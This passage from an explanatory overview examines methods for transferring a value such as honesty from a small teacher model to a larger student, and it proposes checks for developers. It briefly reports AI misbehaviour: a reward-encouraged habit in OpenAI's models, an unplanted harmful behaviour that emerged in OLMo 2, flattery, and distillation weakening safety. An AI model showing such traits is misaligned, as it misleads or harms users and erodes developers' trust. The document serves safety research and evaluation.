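A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A token that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 gets a score of 2.3, while one that rises from 20% to 60% gets only 1.1. Feng and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable if the student starts producing text that both versions of the teacher assign very low probability to. This may be why training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on 6,000.

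*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) improved Direct-OPD by training on only the 10% of positions where the two versions of the teacher differed most. This beat training on every position in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. But training on so few positions might lose a value that shifts many words slightly.

These problems matter most on tasks beyond the small teacher's ability, where the change in the teacher's predictions may be weak evidence of whether the student is being honest.

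### How much of this evidence concerns values?

Direct-OPD was tested only on mathematics. Yu and colleagues also tested code, science questions and instruction-following, but not safety, honesty or fairness. Their results show that a larger student can learn a change from a smaller teacher without taking on the teacher's limitations, but they don't show that this holds for a change in values.

The other methods come closer. Mitchell and colleagues measured harmful replies. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on conversations about being helpful and harmless, though they state that they did not consider safety or honesty when designing it.

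Two of the studies included TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues' method raised the large model's score from 41 to 47. The contrastive method barely changed its students' scores, which rose from 50.2 to 50.3 for Qwen and from 46.8 to 46.9 for Llama. The test is an imperfect measure of honesty, because a model that avoids these misconceptions can still flatter people. None of these studies reports a test of fairness.

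*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) offers more direct evidence about safety. It extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with safety from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and applied it to a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's safety scores improved, with no significant loss of usefulness. The reverse transfer also worked. The method requires two models with internal activity of the same width, and the larger model may already have had much of the behaviour that the pattern strengthened.

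### When the change contains an unwanted trait

Subtracting the earlier model removes only the weaknesses that model already had. If frankness training also made the small model curt, the difference contains both traits. It would likewise contain a habit such as mentioning goblins, which a reward encouraged in OpenAI's models.

The interpretability company Goodfire found a more serious case in OLMo 2, a family of open models. A harmful behaviour that nobody had planted emerged during preference training. Transferring the change from that stage could have transferred the behaviour too. Removing the training examples most closely linked to the behaviour, or reversing their preference labels, reduced it.

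Rare behaviours are hard to find by ordinary testing. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 replies, a developer would need to read about 3,000. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make them easier to find by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after training.

Suppose training raises the probability of a cruel reply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. This multiplies the odds by about 100, so adding the same change a second time would raise the probability to about 9%. Amplifying a change during transfer could therefore make a rare fault in the small model common in the large one. A developer could look for such replies in the small model before transferring anything.

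### The cost of learning from another model's text

Training on another model's answers can damage abilities unrelated to the value. In the contrastive study, ordinary fine-tuning on the small model's answers reduced the Qwen student's score on school mathematics from 80.4% to 75.3%. With the full contrastive method, the student scored 80.2%.

Fine-tuning can weaken a student even when its teacher is the stronger model. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned models on other models' answers to everyday requests. The students mostly kept their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics that required long reasoning. This happened to Qwen students even with stronger teachers, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

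The researchers tentatively suggest that the students adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Training on lists of numbers from another model did much less damage, as did training only on final answers without training the student's reasoning. A little further training on everyday answers that the student had written before distillation usually restored most of its performance. Recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model when the researchers had updated all its parameters.

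This remedy could also weaken the new value. If the student used to flatter people, its old answers will contain flattery. A developer could use only old answers that fit the value, or have the student rewrite the teacher's answers in its own style. In Tang and Yen's experiments, a tendency towards harm survived such rewriting, but those teachers were larger than their students.

A model can become less accurate just by reading a weaker model's reasoning. In *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters took turns reasoning through problems with a model of 1.7 billion. The larger model was not trained, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 96.9% to 93.0%. When the smaller model had learned through reinforcement learning to help a partner, accuracy was 96.1%. The test had only 128 questions, so the difference between 96.9% and 96.1% is a single answer.

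### Checks for a developer

Methods that transfer a change need a control student too. The developer can give another copy of the small model similar training without the value, then transfer the resulting change to a second copy of the large model.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) shows how much the procedure alone can change a model. The method mixes an aligned model's predictions into another model's during generation, and it raised refusals of harmful requests from 38.1% to 91.5% on one test. But in a separate comparison, mixing in an unaligned model of the same size as the aligned one raised refusals by 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the test, and alignment added only about 25 more.

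The students also need tests that are too hard for the teacher to judge. To test honesty, a developer could ask each student to explain proofs in which experts have planted gaps, and count how often it points them out. If the students differ on simple questions but not on these proofs, the value has not carried over to harder cases. Training data that give reasons might then help.

The developer should repeat these tests after every later stage of training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models, found that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. If the control student gets the same later training, the developer can tell whether the teacher's influence has faded or both students have changed for another reason.

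Fixed tests can miss changes that nobody thought to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out. So a developer can also give a language model replies from both students and ask it to describe the differences. This might reveal that the franker student has become curt, even if every test of frankness shows an improvement.
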